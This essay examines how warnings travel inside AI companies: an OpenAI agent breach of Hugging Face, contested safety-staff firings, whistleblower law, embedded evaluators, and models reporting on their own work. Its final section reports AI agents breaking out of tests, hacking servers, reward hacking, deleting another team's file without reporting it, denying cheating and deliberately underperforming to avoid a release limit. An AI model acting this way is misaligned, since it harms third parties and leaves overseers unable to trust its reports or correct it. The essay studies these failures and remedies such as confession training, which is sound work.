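| An AI agent breaks into Hugging Face | July | Mid-July | Hugging Face |
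| OpenAI finds that its own models did it | July | July 21 | OpenAI |

OpenAI's security team first detected unusual activity, according to SecurityBrief US, but Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own servers, and had begun containing it by the time the two companies made contact. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face then told the public that an AI agent was responsible but that it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible the following week.

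A delay of about a week is not strong evidence of concealment, because OpenAI had to establish what its agents had done and Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events to understand its side. But later incidents look less favorable for OpenAI. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion article by three advocates for whistleblowers, describes further attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one that the company kept quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman responded, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." The first people to reveal these incidents were mostly victims, journalists and outside investigators. That fits the prediction that people who aren't responsible for a product report its faults more freely, although victims also have their own reasons to speak.

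It is less clear why the signals in May and June did not stop the tests. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Staff might have been afraid to report what they saw, or managers might have heard about it and decided it was minor. Diane Vaughan's account of Challenger suggests that people may also have grown used to models finding ways around their restrictions. OpenAI's plan to centralize incident handling suggests a more ordinary problem, that each team had only part of the information.

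*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical review, complains that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right. OpenAI commissioned METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to analyze the incident, but their 91-page analysis could not fill the gap either. As Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes, OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, which came after the alert and the e-mails.

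On August 31 OpenAI replied to questions from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a later letter in which Casar and 19 colleagues said the reply did not mention that two employees had warned executives.

### Dismissals with disputed reasons

In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO, which cites The Wall Street Journal, the company said she had committed sex discrimination against a male coworker. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Her dismissal fits the prediction about launches if her opposition was the cause, but the order of events alone can't show that it was.

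OpenAI had also dismissed safety staff over confidentiality before. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo, 2024) reported that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a team devoted to keeping AI safe, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on safety. Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that the supposed leak was a document about safety measures, which he had shared with outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He also said he had angered managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

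A similar dispute began on October 1, 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang, who helped lead a program that assessed the case for a model's safety. OpenAI first said that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On October 9 it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not publish the details.

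The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they engaged with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Each describes a different situation:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation. The letter's account is that the company was still writing its rules as the investigation went on, and that he tried to follow them. He said separately that OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.
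- Balesni was seeking an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor what the models are doing. This required him to talk to outsiders. He says that senior people at OpenAI supported the work, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details from what he shared.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's e-mail account for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

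If Wang's account is right, she is the clearest example of someone punished for reporting her own mistake. She could have closed the message and told nobody. But this assumes that OpenAI fired her because of the e-mail and had no other evidence against her. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company referred to a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations, without specifying them.

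It is also unclear whether OpenAI connects the dismissals to METR. The company did not do so when it spoke to Forlini, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP, reports that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

Details that emerged in mid-October could support either side. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging service Signal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. OpenAI had reason to worry about security, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion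 of bugging an executive meeting room. Disappearing messages also prevent a company from checking what its employees shared. But many people use them for privacy, and Greenblatt worked for an organization that OpenAI had asked to examine the breach.

The dispute therefore depends largely on what the messages contained. If the researchers passed on model designs, OpenAI punished a leak. If they shared only what the evaluators needed to understand the incident, OpenAI dismissed them for reporting it, although they reported it to an outside examiner rather than up the hierarchy. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and the company has not published evidence that they did.

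OpenAI seems unlikely to have dismissed the three researchers simply for criticizing it. All three had posted about AI risks for weeks. In September Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so the company could have punished many other people for public criticism. Unlike most of these critics, Korbak and Balesni had close contact with outside safety organizations, and both men say that OpenAI dismissed them for it.

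On October 29 Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by November 13.

### Whether colleagues became quieter

Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They concede that employees could previously raise concerns and disagree openly, which makes their account less one-sided. But they wrote about a week after losing their jobs, and they had an obvious interest in showing that OpenAI had done wider harm.

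Their claim is plausible even if OpenAI's reasons were good. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the three broke clear rules, in which case she can safely talk to METR if she follows those rules. If they did not, she thinks similar contact would carry a 10 percent chance of dismissal. Her risk of dismissal is then 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent. If she has $1 million in unvested shares, her expected loss from being as open as Korbak says he was is $30,000. OpenAI could reduce this fear without reinstating anyone by setting out exactly what employees may tell outside evaluators. The three researchers asked for such rules in their letter.

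Earlier events suggest the effect may fade. After OpenAI's dismissals in 2024, hundreds of employees still signed a petition in 2026, and some criticized the company under their own names. Public criticism is only a rough guide to what people tell their managers. A better test would compare how many concerns staff raised internally before and after October 1, and what managers did about them.

### Evidence that bad news does get through

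Honest reporting should be easier in AI companies than it was in Soviet factories or at Nokia, because AI companies pay safety teams to find faults. A researcher who discovers that a model behaves dangerously has done her job well. This gives her a reason to report ordinary faults, but not necessarily one that would stop a launch, since the executives in charge of the launch usually also control her team's budget and whether the team exists. OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models, days after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, according to a Financial Times report cited by Calcalist. The company was then preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at $1 trillion. A reorganization can have many causes, and the work may have continued elsewhere, but the timing did little to reassure other safety staff.

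Companies also publish results that make them look bad. OpenAI admitted in its report on the breach that its staff had seen earlier signals, and acknowledged in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor. It also cancelled the release of a later version, Astra 6.1, after finding that it was unreliable and often ignored instructions. The cancellation is the strongest evidence against a simple version of the prediction about launches, because bad news did stop one. But it came after the breach had made OpenAI's safety a public issue, and ignoring instructions makes a product worse for customers as well as less safe. A harder test would be whether a company cancels a release because of a warning about a danger that customers would never notice.

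After the breach, OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models. It later said that when it replayed the events, its new monitoring systems flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. If such systems work as well on new incidents, they will make problems harder to hide, and executives will depend less on employees' willingness to speak up. Someone must still act on the alerts, though, and the test in June was not stopped.

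Skilled researchers can also leave and find other work quickly, so dismissal should frighten them less than it frightened a Nokia manager. Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" before joining Anthropic. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and warned about the race to build more powerful models.

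Being able to leave makes it safer for employees to complain, but those who expect their managers to ignore them may move to a rival instead of arguing. The company then loses people who were willing to report problems, and those who stay may be more comfortable with its decisions. The option to leave also gives little protection to employees who have large unvested shareholdings or who think all the leading companies have the same faults.

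The public record can't show how common any of this is, because it contains only people who spoke publicly. Suppose 100 researchers at each of two companies find a serious problem. At the first company, 99 report it internally and get it fixed, and one meets resistance and goes to a newspaper. At the second, 99 keep quiet and one goes to a newspaper, so readers see one complaint from each company.

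OpenAI appears in most of the known disputes. It may treat safety concerns worse than Anthropic and Google DeepMind do, but it also attracts more press attention, and its employees may have felt freer to criticize it. In Edmondson's hospital study, the units with the most reported errors were generally the ones where staff spoke most openly. A company with no public disputes may be resolving concerns well or discouraging people from raising them. An anonymous survey of safety staff, like the one of Boeing's inspectors, would help distinguish these possibilities by recording whether anyone had pressed them to drop or soften a finding.

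## Whether the law and outside evaluators can carry warnings out of AI companies

Executives at OpenAI did not act after two employees e-mailed a warning about poor monitoring. When that happens, an employee can take the warning to a government official or an independent evaluator. Whistleblower law is meant to make that step safer. For the engineer with the faulty switch, the law would lower r, what she stands to lose by reporting. She would also need some chance, p, that her report would lead somebody to act.

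### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, such as an engineer who reports a colleague for forging a test certificate. It often does not protect a researcher who warns that a new model could escape from its test environment, because few laws govern how securely a company must test a model. The Right to Warn letter criticized this gap in 2024.

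In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) find it unclear whether any current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and told a government body. The United States has no single whistleblower statute. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Protection for private-sector workers is generally tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of legal violations.

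A legislature can close this gap by protecting warnings about the danger itself, or by making the dangerous conduct illegal so that ordinary whistleblower protection applies. California has done some of both.

### California's SB 53

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect the following January. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large developers and have extra duties. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers as of late January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Companies don't always publish how much computing they use, so outsiders can't be sure which others qualify.

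The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an engineer from another team who happens to find a safety fault probably does not, and neither does a contractor. They have only California's older protection for people who report illegal acts.

A qualifying employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal standard, which has no such minimum. If an employee had warned in June 2026 only that OpenAI's agents would break into another company's servers, the warning would probably not have qualified, unless the employee could reasonably argue that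 agents outside the company's control might do something far worse.

The employee can also report a violation of SB 53 itself, which may be more useful in practice. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who sees the company skip a safeguard promised in the framework can report that without having to predict any deaths.

The law protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or independent evaluators.

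Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for employees who believe in good faith that there is a problem of either kind. The company must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). It must also remind employees of their rights in writing every year and have them acknowledge the notice. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but welcomes the reminders and the channel.

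The monthly updates address a complaint from Boeing employees that they did not always learn what happened to the reports they made through Speak Up. The quarterly summaries take a concern past a manager who would rather forget it, which raises p a little. But a quarterly summary can come too late. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between the day an internal team saw models reach the internet and the attack on Hugging Face, so a summary could have reached the directors after the damage. These provisions also do not require the directors to act on what they read.

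An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and recover attorney's fees if she wins. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized totals of employee reports, which should give the first indication of whether anyone uses the law.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect private-sector AI employees who warn of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower provisions. All three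 were still proposals in August, when Sayidali and colleagues compared them.

Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the three. It would protect reports made inside or outside the company, as long as the employee reasonably believed them, and it would void contracts that force employees to take disputes to private arbitration. The defense amendment also covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues still see gaps in all three, and are themselves campaigning for stronger protection.

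These bills would make reporting less risky for many more people than SB 53 does, but they would do less to ensure that warnings are heeded. If the danger is lawful, the same gap in the law that left the employee unprotected also leaves the official who receives the warning with no violation to prosecute. The official may be able to do little except tell other officials or ask the company to reconsider.

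### The European Union's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises makers of general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to such a company can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. They can stay anonymous and still answer the office's follow-up questions. NASA's analysts can similarly question a pilot who files a safety report before they delete the pilot's name.

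Since August 2, 2026, the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers has also applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. If a person shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, her employer must prove that it had another justification.

The EU's protection is ordinary whistleblower law and covers only reports of breaches. It fits AI better than its American counterpart because the AI Act makes more of the dangerous conduct illegal. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents, examine models and impose fines, so the EU's law does more than the other instruments to raise the chance that a report leads to action.

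The directive gives less protection to employees of the largest American companies. A researcher in San Francisco can send the office a report, but the directive works through the employment laws of EU member states. Those laws would not normally stop a Californian employer from dismissing her, so her best protection is to remain anonymous.

### Proving why somebody lost a job

A ban on retaliation helps only employees who can prove it happened. An OpenAI safety executive lost her job in early 2026 after opposing erotica on ChatGPT, and she denies the reason the company gave. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove her dismissal was retaliation, and that her former colleagues will have noticed.

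SB 53 makes retaliation easier for an employee to prove. She has to show only that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

Suppose that a researcher would lose 100 if she were dismissed, and that a warning carries a 10 percent chance of dismissal, so r, the expected penalty for speaking, is 10. A court would restore 80 of the 100 if she won. If she expects to win three cases in ten, r falls to 0.1 × (100 − 24) = 7.6. If the easier standard raises that to six in ten, r falls to 5.2. Suppose also that she values preventing the harm at 10 and would face no penalty for staying silent. With no legal protection, she would not gain by speaking even if she were certain that somebody would act. Under the harder standard, she speaks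 up if p, the chance that somebody acts, is above 0.76, and under the easier standard she does so if it is above 0.52.

The calculation leaves out how the employer might respond. A company that expects to lose in court may retaliate less often, which would lower r further. It may also choose penalties that are harder to prove and that a court can do little about, such as not inviting the researcher to discussions.

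Secrecy complicates these cases too, because a warning about a model may have to include details of how it works that a rival or a hostile government could use. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so it too doesn't cover warnings about dangers that are legal. Laws that protect confidential reports to officials, but not to newspapers, help protect a company's legitimate secrets, but they leave the public dependent on officials who may not understand the reports. Evaluators with technical training could help officials interpret them.

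### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see confidential information and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

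METR had already been working inside Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has worked out how to control them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. It drew on about fifteen interviews with staff and on internal data about computing, headcount and test scores.

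METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the speed-up.

Anthropic's public risk report in August had been milder, describing AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested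 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was softer than what the company's own staff had written, much like the engineer's memo about "some questions". Here, though, the softening was in what the company told the public. The doubts were already in an internal document, so the case does not show that anyone inside Anthropic hid them from a superior.

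The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that this threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in the August report posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review, took its results to show that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been crossed too.

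Anthropic had written in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" this second threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's report may have hastened the change, though Anthropic was evidently already close to making it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could check little of the assessment for themselves. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

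A month before the redactions, Cotra (2026) had explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why such redactions are harmful. Publishing the evidence lets other scientists tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies, whereas publishing only a verdict leaves the public to trust the evaluators' judgment. METR's figures left room for a good deal of judgment.

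Anthropic would avoid most of the harm it describes by giving the full evidence to a body that can keep it secret. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), a letter from the chair of a British parliamentary committee, shows that the company had declined to give the committee an unredacted copy of METR's report. On December 4, Byrne asked to receive one in confidence within a week. Anthropic's answer will indicate whether it is keeping the evidence only from competitors or also from lawmakers.

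### The White House accord and OpenAI's four assessors

In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments was to partner with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", as Koch recounts, but no court can enforce them. The commitment to outside evaluation also leaves open how much the auditor or evaluator will see.

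Sam Altman had gone further on September 12, when he called employee-like access for evaluators a great idea. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups: Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyzes the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of Altman's pledge, and calls all four good choices. The published terms show the difference:

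| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A few models, including their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| What the company can keep out | Some non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
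| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted information | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is serious because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests. However, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly. A warning about an internal model could therefore reach the board without going through the managers whose work Transluce examines, but it could not reach the public.

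Apollo Research and OpenAI soon disagreed about the scope of their arrangement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that the team would examine training, testing and internal use. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Whichever account is correct, Apollo could complain publicly only because it had negotiated the right to describe the limits of its work. An employee whose manager narrowed a test in the same way would normally have no such right.

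### Whether an invited guest can be independent

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot send them away, whereas METR has about 35 employees and needs Anthropic's permission to stay. By its own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of them. It takes no money from the companies for its assessments but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks could be worth millions of dollars.

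METR's record is the best evidence that it isn't only trying to keep its access to Anthropic. In a May review of the company's previous risk report, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. It pointed out, for instance, that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR published a more worrying estimate than the company's own.

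But neither finding did Anthropic much harm. METR agreed both times that the models posed little catastrophic risk, and Amodei had already named the acceleration as his first concern in September, when he called for the industry to slow down. A finding that a profitable model was too dangerous to release would be a much harder test of METR's independence and of Anthropic's tolerance for it.

A company can also get a favorable report from an honest evaluator by picking one whose views are already favorable. Suppose five honest evaluators would put the chance of a serious accident at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent. A company that knows their leanings can invite the one who will answer 1, and the public will read 1 percent when the average expert opinion is 3. This is a reason to have someone other than management choose the evaluator. At Anthropic, one candidate is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which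 helps choose the company's directors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report and had not used it.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

Like other auditors, evaluators can find a fault by searching a company's records, even if no one reports it. But if the records don't contain what worries the staff, evaluators depend on conversations like METR's interviews at Anthropic.

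These conversations are risky for employees because SB 53 does not protect a report to an outside evaluator, even one the employer has invited. The October dismissals at OpenAI, whatever their true cause, gave staff there another reason to be cautious. California could reduce the risk by protecting reports to evaluators who have a duty to keep the company's secrets.

Apollo's agreement also bars its staff from publishing anything they learn from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but Apollo may have to ask OpenAI to approve an employee's warning before publishing it. When few people know about a problem, OpenAI could work out from the request roughly who had talked. Apollo can protect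 the employee by finding the same facts in training records or test results, but it cannot do this for a researcher's private judgment that a model is not ready.

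## When the one reporting is an AI model

At AI companies, an AI model may now be the first to see a test fail. Models write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the research, so a researcher may learn of a failure only from a model's summary of its own work.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief from 金融界, summarizes a securities filing that puts the share at over 90 percent by September. It also reports that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, and that Claude takes part in experiments, model evaluations and security audits. An engineer who had just enough time to check all her code in 2024 could check about 2 percent of her code now at the same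 reading speed.

Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. Anthropic based this on ratings by its own models, so the estimate too is partly a model's report.

### How training can punish bad news

Developers train models partly by reinforcement. They score a model's answers to tasks and adjust the model to make the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. The scorer is often a second model, called a reward model. If the scorer rewards work that looks successful, a model that admits failure loses reward.

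Suppose a model cannot get a program to work. The scorer gives 1 for work it accepts and 0 for everything else, and it accepts three in ten false claims of success. An honest admission scores 0, while a false claim scores 0.3 on average. This is punishment for failure, since a failure the scorer detects also gets 0. As with the engineer and her heater switch, punishing failure is enough to make concealment advantageous whenever discovery is uncertain. The model need not work this out, because training makes the higher-scoring behavior more common.

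The developer could subtract 1 for every false claim the scorer catches. A false claim would then earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, less than admitting failure. But on a harder task, where the scorer accepts six false claims in ten, a false claim would earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, again more than admitting failure. The developer could instead give 0.4 for an honest admission, like the wage for a reported failure in Levitt and Snyder's contract. That would narrow the gap between success and admitted failure from 1 to 0.6, so training would push the model less strongly toward solving the task.

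OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes two related problems. Some training data rewards a confident guess more than admitting uncertainty, which teaches models to state things they don't know. Models can also become too agreeable when training gives too much weight to what users prefer. The second problem resembles the yes-man problem in Prendergast's model.

### How often models cheat, and whether they admit it

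Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents do this. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

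| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

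The tracker measures cheating, which is different from failing to report it. An agent that cheats in 4 percent of runs and never admits it misleads its users more often than one that cheats in 30 percent of runs and admits it nine times in ten, because the second hides its cheating in only 3 percent of runs. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The other team might have fixed the mistake quickly if the agent had mentioned it.

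*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tests. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others. When staff asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not reliably acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they mentioned the action but said it was allowed. AISI thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules, in which case calling the action allowed was an honest mistake.

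### Paying a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make models better at admitting such things by training them to write what it calls confessions. A confession is a second output that the model writes after its main answer when the developer asks for one. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.

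The main answer earns a reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, while the confession earns a separate reward only for honesty. Neither reward affects the other, so a model that admits it cheated on a task loses none of its task reward and earns more for the honest confession.

The scorer usually does not know whether the model cheated, and a model that can fool a scorer about a task might also fool one about a confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they still expect training to favor honest confessions. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while cheating has a 50 percent chance of fooling them. Training will then favor cheating. Suppose a false denial also has a 50 percent chance of fooling the scorer of the confession. A model that cheated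 can show exactly how it did so, which makes an honest confession easy to check. If the scorer therefore accepts honest confessions 90 percent of the time, training will favor confessing honestly, even though both scorers are equally easy to fool.

OpenAI tested this by training a model with a scorer that was bad at counting. The tasks specified how many words each sentence should have, and the model learned to add false word counts, such as "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. The scorer became worse at detecting broken instructions during training. The same scorer also judged the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

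OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess, then gave it tests that were designed to provoke bad behavior and differed from its training tasks. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had broken its instructions in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its violations.

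Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not detect its mistake. Like the managers who sincerely thought Challenger's joint was safe, a model cannot report a problem it has not detected, such as a subtle fault it introduced into an experiment.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved round of training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, it became much more likely to report that it had broken a specific instruction and less likely to report that it was unsure what had happened.

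One test seemed to go the other way. The model had a reason to do badly on purpose, because it was told that a score above 50 percent would stop its developers from releasing it. After training, the model more often failed to confess fully. In most of these cases it admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit. These cases, which Barak and colleagues regard as borderline, are also a good example of softening, since a developer who read only that some answers were wrong would conclude that the model lacked the ability.

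Developers can also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. In the comparisons by Barak and colleagues, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, though confessions helped on some tests. Many of these tests looked for subtle influences on an answer, such as a hint, rather than wrongdoing, so they did not suit confessions well. Confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning. But their format is fixed, so a model may honestly answer the questions developers ask but not "questions we did not know to ask for".

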